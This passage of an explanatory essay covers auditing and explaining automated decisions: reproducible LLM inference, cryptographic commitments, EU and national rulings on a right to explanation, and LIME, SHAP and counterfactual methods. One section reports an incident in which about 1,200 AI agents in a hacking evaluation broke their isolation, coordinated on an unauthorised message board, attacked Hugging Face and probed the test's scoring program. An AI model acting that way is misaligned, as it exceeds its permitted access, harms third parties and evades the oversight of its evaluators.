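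The order of addition changes even when the equipment stays the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that parallel processing is an incomplete explanation. Many engineers blamed it because a graphics chip performs thousands of calculations at once, and these may finish in an unpredictable order. But in a test the post describes, a graphics chip multiplies the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times, and the results are identical to the last bit.

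The lab instead attributes the differences mainly to other customers' requests. A provider groups many people's requests into a batch because that is cheaper, and the chip splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt may therefore get a different answer on a busy afternoon than at night. The customer doesn't normally know which requests shared her batch, and the provider may not have recorded them.

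A model's output can also vary without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent a model one prompt on its own and got two different texts in four runs. The variation stopped when they switched off one component of the software. They also studied 188 requests for a model to write an instruction for another program, and two of the instructions changed when the batch was arranged differently. An auditor can't tell in advance which decisions will be affected.

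### Making replay reliable

Engineers can remove most of this variation, though this slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they always use the same order, whatever the batch size. A user's summary on OpenAI's forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts before the change and only one after it. It also reports that the change lengthened a test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, have since built on this work.

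Two newer methods slow down only the requests that need to be reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model generate text quickly, checks it against a fixed procedure and goes back wherever the two differ. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that must be reproducible. BlockLock fixes the shape of the calculation for a protected request, so other people's requests can't alter it. Qi and colleagues report identical results in all their tests, but they guarantee this only within a single deployment with the same hardware, software, number format and batch size.

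This seriously restricts outside auditors. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor can check for an exact match if the model, software and device are all fixed, but that real deployments often mix several types of chip and use customised software. The auditor would need a copy of the provider's set-up or access to the original.

The auditor may not need an exact match, though. If the applicant's score comes back as 612.0000001, the difference is far too small to explain an eight-point gap. Rounding matters for a scoring model when an applicant is almost exactly at the cut-off. The bank can avoid this by rounding scores to whole points before comparing them, though a few scores will then fall on the boundary between two points. With a language model, the auditor can feed the recorded text back in and check whether each token was at or near the top of the model's ranking. In many cases this would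 reveal a different model or an invented answer, but it would not establish which of two almost equally likely answers the model gave that day, so she has to rely on the recorded output for that.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

The bank holds the records that might incriminate it, so a forum has reason to worry that it will tamper with them. A cryptographic commitment can help to detect this. The bank puts a record of the applicant's file, the model version, the cut-off and the score through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single digit in the record produces a completely different string, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same string. The bank gives the string to the regulator on the day of the decision. If the applicant later sues, the bank produces the record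 and the court recomputes the string. If the two strings match, the record hasn't changed since the bank gave the regulator the string.

The bank should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody who knew the rest of the record could find her score by trying every possible score until the string matched. The bank can commit to its model in the same way without revealing the model to competitors. Each new log entry can also include the previous entry's string, so that once someone outside the bank holds a later string, nobody can remove an earlier entry unnoticed.

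A commitment proves nothing about what happened before the bank made it. If a clerk typed in the wrong income, the string can only show whether that figure was changed later. The log also doesn't show decisions that were never entered in it. The bank might also commit to one model and use another, which a court could detect by replaying the decision. A zero-knowledge proof would let the bank prove that the committed model gives 612 for the committed file without showing either to anyone. Kroll and colleagues combined these tools in an earlier proposal, the Accountable Algorithms protocol.

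*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) presents an automated way to check such schemes and uses Kroll's protocol as one of its examples. It defines accountability much more narrowly than Bovens does. A protocol provides accountability if it can identify every party that caused a security violation by breaking the protocol's rules. A bank that secretly swapped its model would break those rules, but a bank that openly committed to a discriminatory model and applied it exactly would not.

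### A case about what a system relied on

Good records of individual decisions may still leave out why an organisation designed its process as it did. This mattered in the English Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen Danish Customs and Tax Administration v Solo Capital Partners* (2025). Between 2012 and 2015, the Danish tax authority (SKAT) paid about £1.4 billion on 4,170 invalid claims for refunds of dividend tax. SKAT sued those it held responsible, alleging that they had deceived it with false statements in the claim documents. Under English law, it had to prove that those statements had led it to pay.

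According to the judgment, one SKAT employee, Sven Nielsen, handled up to about 80 claims a day, checking that the right form and documents were there and that the figures agreed. The judge found that it was not Nielsen's job to consider what the documents meant, so he had not personally relied on the alleged statements. This is a more manual process than the "largely automated" system described in the law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026).

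SKAT argued that its system had relied on them instead. The Commercial Court accepted that this is possible in principle. If a program rejects every online application with a certain box unticked, and its designers required the tick because it would be a statement by the applicant, then that statement can induce the program's acceptance even though nobody reads it. The judge saw no reason to treat a clerk's mechanical check differently.

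But SKAT offered no evidence about how or why it had designed the system, and none of its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the design. It relied on a legal presumption that a false statement likely to influence someone did influence them. The judge counted SKAT's failure to call evidence against it. He also described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and concluded from the documents and testimony that SKAT had known the forms did not establish a right to a refund and had paid anyway.

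Dechert reads the case as a warning that firms using opaque AI will struggle to prove a fraudster deceived them if they can't explain how their systems were designed to rely on certain information. That seems right, but SKAT might have lost even with better records, since they might only have confirmed what the judge inferred. Dechert's statement that a system's inadequacy will be "fatal" to a fraud claim goes too far, because the judge stressed that a victim's failure to spot a fraud is no defence. The Court of Appeal is due to hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027, so the ruling may not stand.

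If the bank sued a borrower for lying about her income, it could rerun her application with her true income to see whether the lie changed the result. But the judge's example of the ticked box also depended on what the designers had in mind, which is harder to show for a learned formula. The bank would need a record that its staff had included income because they expected applicants to state it truthfully.

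### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, can leave far more records than a loan decision does. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were likely its own agents, which were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

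METR used the records to count the agents involved. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR was less definite about the motive, but the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

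The motive was understandably harder to establish than the numbers. Investigators can count messages from a complete log, but to find a motive they have to interpret what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Replay would help little, because investigators would have to recreate the order in which hundreds of agents read one another's messages, along with the state of an outside company's computers on those days.

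### What a perfect replay leaves out

A loan decision is far easier to replay. Suppose the bank kept the applicant's complete file, preserved the model, ensured that its arithmetic runs the same way each time, and lodged a commitment with the regulator on the day of the decision. An auditor runs the file through the model a thousand times and gets the recorded score of 612 every time. She then knows that the recorded score is genuine and that this model produces it from this file.

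She still can't tell the applicant why the number was low. She could reproduce it from the file and the formula, but doing so doesn't show whether the cause was the applicant's debts, her short time in her job, or some combination of the two.

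## What the law counts as an explanation

Whether the bank owes the applicant the reasons for her score depends on where she lives and how much of the decision a person made. Laws differ on what the decision-maker must explain, to whom, and how plainly. They differ most on what happens when nobody can explain the system.

### The argument over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask for information later. Under all three, the information includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly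 significant effects on someone. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a right by itself.

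In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the regulation requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of individual decisions. Controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they thought it required no more. They also noted that the European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the preamble.

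Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if a person without technical training can understand it and it helps her exercise her other rights. They also doubted that explaining the system could be clearly separated from explaining the decision, because a complete explanation of a fixed formula, together with the applicant's file, also explains her score.

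That is true of a simple scorecard, though less helpful for a model with four hundred interacting inputs. But Selbst and Powles had the better argument about Article 15, because a person can make a request under it after a refusal, when there is already a specific decision to explain.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

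CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company's only explanation of its method had been that it gave certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not understand from this how it had arrived at her score.

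That ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert said it should include the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

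There was good reason to check the information the company had given CK, because it showed that she had very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to her being refused. The Vienna court worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if a controller could simply give a false account.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22. They cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision. The Court also cited Recital 71 and found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The ruling largely contradicts the argument by Wachter and her colleagues on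 this central point.

The words "actually applied" matter because CK had received a misleading score. The Court held that if the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" the company described, the company had to explain the difference. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough.

The Court also held that a controller does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough on its own. The bank also could not meet its duty to the refused applicant by emailing her four hundred coefficients or a log of every multiplication.

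As an example of what might be enough, the Court said that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The bank might tell the applicant that she would have reached 620 with €4,000 less debt. Such a counterfactual explanation is short and easy to understand, and engineers have methods for computing one. However, it reveals little about the procedure or principles behind her score. The statement about her debt could be accurate while omitting that her postcode lowered her score by forty points. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent, and this example is a good reason to doubt that it does.

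The wording also leaves some room for evasion. According to the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must understand how it used them. A bank that wants to disclose as little as possible will prefer the judgment's sentence. But the formal ruling requires an explanation of the procedure and principles, which a bare list of data would hardly provide.

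The Court added that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty. It did not say what happens if the controller cannot explain its system, but the ruling implies that a bank using an opaque model breaches Article 15 whenever someone entitled to a true and intelligible account asks for one and the bank cannot give it.

### Trade secrets and companies that only sell scores

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see.

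The applicant therefore gets an account she can read, while the judge may get the formula and use it to check whether that account is true. This partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, but only in cases that reach a judge.

Another obstacle is that many lenders buy scores from another company. The lender may not know the formula, and the scoring company may argue that it made no decision. In *Case C-634/21* (2023), a dispute over SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

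German courts have since been working out what SCHUFA must explain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a consumer who was refused a loan after receiving a score of 85.96%. On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights produced the score.

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more detailed ruling, issued by the Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026. The court overturned four judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden, partly because the claimants had worded two of their requests too vaguely. Although SCHUFA formally won, the court's reasoning favours consumers. If a score decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of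 data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret.

This is considerably more than a counterfactual provides. It is easier to produce for a scorecard than for a model in which the effect of one input depends on many others, because such a model has no single set of weights to report.

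The right still depends on how heavily the bank relied on the score, which consumers usually cannot observe. The Dresden court must examine this for each score separately. Rijo reports that the federal judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

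### Decisions that a person makes with a model's help

If the loan officer considers the applicant's whole file as well as the score, and makes a genuine decision of her own, the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR's right to an explanation may then not apply, unless the score was decisive. Article 86 of the AI Act was written for cases like this. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the bank's scoring model. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

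The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It also does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as roads and electricity.

It is unclear how far into the model such an explanation must go. The bank might tell the applicant that an officer considered her score, her income and her four months in her present job, and refused her mainly because the score was below 620. That describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not where the score came from. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) presents Article 86 as a way for consumers to learn why a decision went against them and whether it was fair. On that reading, the bank would also have to give some reasons for the score, at least when the score determined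 the decision.

There is also some doubt about whether Article 86 applies yet. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, but the guide predates the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a German law firm's summary, the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August unless the amendment had postponed them, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies.

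A bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 and does not apply until then, so no system would count as high-risk before that date. The literal reading seems stronger, because legislators chose which sections to postpone and left Article 86 off the list, but a court would have to confirm it.

If that is correct, applicants get the right to an explanation before they get much help in using it. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them starts later, because it is in Section 3. The developer's duty to give the bank information that helps it interpret the system's output is in Section 2 and also starts later. For more than a year, a bank that rents its model might owe applicants explanations while its supplier has no duty under the Act to help it provide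 them.

A Bulgarian court has already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. The telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the article covered the company's automatic method of calculating fees. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions on 25 November 2024, covering transparency, human review and fairness. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), the first question is whether the article entitles a consumer to know what elements go into the company's charges and how it calculates them.

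Case C-806/24 may not produce an answer, because ordinary telephone billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III and the dispute began before Article 86 could apply under any interpretation. Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither this reference nor a second one could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The Court does not appear to have ruled on either.

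The second reference, C-245/25, comes from the same court in Sofia and concerns a dispute between two insurers. An expert witness had used someone else's software, adjusted its settings and checked the results against his own professional knowledge. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the court asks whether that check satisfies the right to an explanation, or whether the expert must explain the algorithm behind every calculation. The court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not apply yet.

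EU Law Radar points out that a duty to disclose everything would keep most commercial software out of court, while under a weaker duty, how much anyone can explain could depend on the software's licence. The Court of Justice faced a similar choice in CK's case and required a readable account for the person and confidential disclosure to a judge. It could do the same here, though an expert who cannot obtain the algorithm cannot disclose it to the judge.

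Two other EU laws are more specific. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers demand a clear explanation of any automated assessment of their creditworthiness, including its logic and risks, and a review of the decision. The Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, gives people who work through apps a right to an explanation of decisions that automated systems make or support. A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must give written reasons. Under both laws, there is much less need to argue over whether a decision was "solely" automated.

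### What Dutch regulators expect

The Court's ruling left controllers to work out what counts as an adequate explanation. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on this on 21 April 2026. They cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a 31-page document covering uses from online car hire to loan assessments.

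The draft requires two forms of explanation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) notes. A general explanation describes how the organisation makes such decisions, and a specific one explains the decision about a particular person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had made the same distinction to argue that the GDPR requires only the general kind.

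The authority also recommends layered explanations. The bank could first tell the applicant in two sentences that her debts and short time in her job lowered her score, then link to a page on how it weighed each factor. This helps to meet both the GDPR's requirement to be brief and the requirement to give enough detail to contest a decision.

Language models make the specific explanation much harder to write. When the authority announced a workshop on the draft, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, it said that employers are increasingly building these models into workplace software and warned that opaque systems pose serious risks to transparency. Its concern follows from the words "actually applied". An employer that asks a language model to reject job applicants and then explain each rejection will get fluent reasons, but has no guarantee that they describe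 what produced the rejection.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The authority planned to publish the guidance later that year, but no final version seems to have appeared yet.

The Dutch authority's largest fine in this area, €824,990,000 against Uber on 17 August 2026, concerned the prior question of whether a company could leave the decisions to software at all. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, traces it to a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and had shut down accounts, sometimes permanently, over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which cost drivers their income from the platform.

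Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the authority's finding that Uber violated the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. A better explanation would have addressed only the second finding. In December 2023, the authority had fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, less than an eightieth of the new sum.

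Uber plans to appeal the decision and maintains that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total.

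### Forbidding systems that nobody has mastered

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, ruled more directly than the Court of Justice on what should happen when nobody can explain a system. A 2018 statute allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. The Conseil upheld it on 12 June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), but only because of the conditions attached. The authority must disclose the algorithm's main rules on request, and people must be able to appeal. If the authority can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on that algorithm alone.

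The Conseil also required the authority to have mastery ("maîtrise") of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Conseil concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This does not forbid machine learning as such, because a model that a tax office trains once, tests and approves does not revise its own rules while in use. The duty to explain in detail is harder to satisfy. An official may have approved an opaque model and controlled every change to it without mastering it in the Conseil's sense. If the person asks, French administrative law requires the authority to explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it processed and where they came from, how it weighted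 them in her case, and what operations it carried out. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if the authority fails to disclose that it used an algorithm.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, reached a similar position in 2019 after schoolteachers challenged a national recruitment program. Software had assigned them to posts, sending some to distant provinces without regard to their preferences, and nobody could tell them how it had made the assignments. In judgment 2270 of 8 April, the court held that citizens and judges must be able to know an algorithm fully, including who wrote it, what data it uses and what priorities it assigns. The court also required the administration to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. The teachers won because the administration had not made its method intelligible.

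A second judgment, number 8472 of 13 December 2019, dealt with commercial secrecy. The court reasoned that companies which supply such tools to public authorities accept the transparency that public power requires. This approach is stricter than the balancing exercise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is easier to justify when the state makes the decision, because a teacher cannot apply to a different ministry instead.

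Allocating teachers to posts also follows rules that legislators wrote in advance, so a formula can be based on a legal rule. A learned credit model may not match any rule its owner could have written down, so an authority that used one would find it very difficult to meet the Italian requirement. Both countries' rulings let an authority use only a system it can explain. They do not apply to a private bank, which has a duty to explain only once it has refused someone.

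### Reasons for refusal outside the EU

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender may not say only that she failed to reach the required score, so the bank could not lawfully give "612 is below 620" as its explanation. It would have to name the main factors, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" or "length of employment".

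The official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. She might therefore learn that the length of her employment mattered, but not how much longer she would have needed to stay in her job. American law requires a less detailed explanation than the German ruling on SCHUFA, but it covers more people because it applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

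The reasons must be those the lender actually used. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees lenders, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. An agency can withdraw a circular, but the requirement to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B.

State laws extend similar duties beyond credit. California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that wholly or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and finance. A person can ask for information about the system's purpose, its logic and how the business used its output in her case. The business may withhold trade secrets. California's privacy law excludes much of the data that banks hold because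 a federal statute already covers it, so a refused borrower would often have to rely on the federal credit notice.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute combined the two approaches by requiring both the principal reasons for an adverse decision and a statement of how, and how much, the AI system contributed to it. Legislators postponed the statute in 2025, before it took effect, and took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189.

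The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR and lifted the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records. An organisation must still give people information about significant decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The right to meaningful information about the logic involved remains, but British courts need not read it as the Court of Justice did, because that court's judgments since Brexit do not bind them.

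South Korea is the clearest contrast with the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, entitles affected people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, but only as far as technically and reasonably possible. A Korean company can argue that its model is too complex to explain, an excuse the Court of Justice has ruled out under the GDPR.

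How much this exception matters depends on what counts as an explanation. A post-hoc method can produce a list of reasons for almost any model, so a company could rarely claim that giving some explanation was technically impossible. It would have a much better case if the law required it to show that the reasons reflect how the model produced its output. A European bank that relied on a post-hoc method would have the same difficulty showing this, because the Court of Justice requires the bank to explain what it actually did.

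## Computing an explanation from a model

Whether a post-hoc explanation describes how the model reached its output depends on what the method calculates. This is easiest to see with a model small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lender looks for only two faults, a late payment and a short credit history, and approves anyone who scores at least 650:

| File | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 700 | Approved |
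| Late payment only | 690 | Approved |
| Short history only | 680 | Approved |
| Both faults | 600 | Refused |

The applicant has both a late payment and a short history. On an otherwise clean file, a late payment lowers the score by 10 points and a short history lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 100. The other 70 points come from the combination, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

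### Models that people can read

The lender could publish its whole model in one line. Let L be 1 if there is a late payment and 0 if not, and let H be the same for a short history:

score = 700 − 10L − 20H − 70LH

It could also use a rule list, a series of if-then statements that the program tries in order. One rule gives the right decision for all four files: if there is a late payment and a short history, refuse; otherwise, approve.

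Another readable type is the additive model, which has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a starting score, and each function f depends on a single input, so a person can draw it as a curve and read off the points for any value. A credit scorecard is a simple additive model. No additive model can reproduce the lender's four scores, because a late payment lowers the score by 10 points on one file and 80 on another. The closest additive model starts at 717.5 and deducts 45 for a late payment and 55 for a short history. Its scores are each off by 17.5 points but lead to the same four decisions.

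Engineers can add interactions back, as the lender's formula does with its last term. One interaction is easy to read, but a model with 400 inputs has 79,800 possible pairs.

### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one output of an opaque model by fitting a readable model around it. The program invents many variants of the applicant's file and has the opaque model score each one. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a linear one, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the real file. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

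Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, x′ is a variant of the file, π(x′) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses.

The two-fault example has only four possible files. If they all count equally and there is no penalty, the fit is the additive model above, so LIME gives −45 for the late payment and −55 for the short history. If each one-fault file instead counts a quarter as much as the applicant's own, and the clean file a sixteenth, the numbers become −66 and −76. As the weights concentrate further on her file, they approach −80 and −90, matching the 80 points she would gain by removing only the late payment and the 90 she would gain by removing only the short history.

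These pairs are all calculated correctly. They differ because the engineer has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to consider, and the explanation the applicant receives normally won't include this choice. If the penalty allows only one input, LIME will keep the short history and leave out the late payment.

### Dividing the points between the inputs

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The program starts from a reference file, changes one input at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much the score changes. An input's effect can depend on the order of the changes, so the program averages it over every possible order.

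With two faults there are two orders. Starting from the clean file, adding the late payment first takes the score from 700 to 690, and the short history then takes it to 600. Adding the short history first takes it to 680, and the late payment then takes it to 600. The late payment costs 10 points in one order and 80 in the other, an average of 45. The short history costs 90 and 20, an average of 55. These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up to the full 100 points. The general formula for an input j is

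φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that excludes j. Here d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from reference files. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

An applicant could easily misread the result by assuming that removing the late payment would gain her 45 points. She would then expect a score of 645, which is still a refusal, but her score would actually be 680. She couldn't work this out from the Shapley values alone. A second lender might give 700 for a clean file, 640 for a late payment alone, 630 for a short history alone and 600 for both. Its Shapley values would also be −45 and −55, but it would refuse her even if she had only one fault.

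The result also depends on the reference file. If the lender compares her with someone who has a short history but no late payment, the late payment gets −80 and the short history, which both people have, gets 0. If the lender compares her with someone who has only a late payment, the late payment gets 0 and the short history gets −90. The lender could also apply the method to the decision instead of the score, and each fault would then account for half of the refusal.

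### Searching for a different outcome

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell. To compute one, a program looks for the nearest file that gets a different result:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 650

where x is the applicant's file, x′ is an alternative and d measures the distance between them.

In the example, the search finds two facts that would each get her the loan if changed. She would score 680 without the late payment, or 690 without the short history. She couldn't have learned this from the Shapley values. Which change is nearer depends on how the lender measures distance. It might measure it by the number of changes, how many months they would take, or how unusual the resulting file would be.

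The Court of Justice suggested that this type of statement might be transparent enough. The applicant learns from it that the late payment changed the outcome, but not that a late payment would have done no harm on a file with a longer history.

### The lender's choice among true explanations

The lender can therefore give the applicant any of these explanations:

- Without the late payment, we would have approved you.
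- Without the short credit history, we would have approved you.
- Compared with a clean file, your short history cost 55 points and your late payment 45.
- Compared with someone who also has a short history, your late payment cost 80 points and your history nothing.
- Neither fault would have led to a refusal by itself.

All five are true of the same model and the same file, but they would lead her to do different things. Suppose she paid on time, and the credit bureau recorded a late payment because it mixed her up with someone else. If the lender mentions the late payment, she can have the record corrected and get the loan this week, but if it mentions only her short credit history, she may wait two years before applying again. A lender that wants to avoid disputes has a reason to mention the short history, since she can hardly deny it.

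The lender's formula fits on one line, so opacity does not cause this problem. But an applicant who has the whole formula can work out all five answers herself, and the lender can no longer choose among them.

The choice is far wider in realistic models. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022) applied a common type of opaque model to German Credit, a public dataset that describes each loan applicant with 20 inputs. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

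### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed. Most of them expected the methods to pick out the same top inputs, even if the numbers differed.

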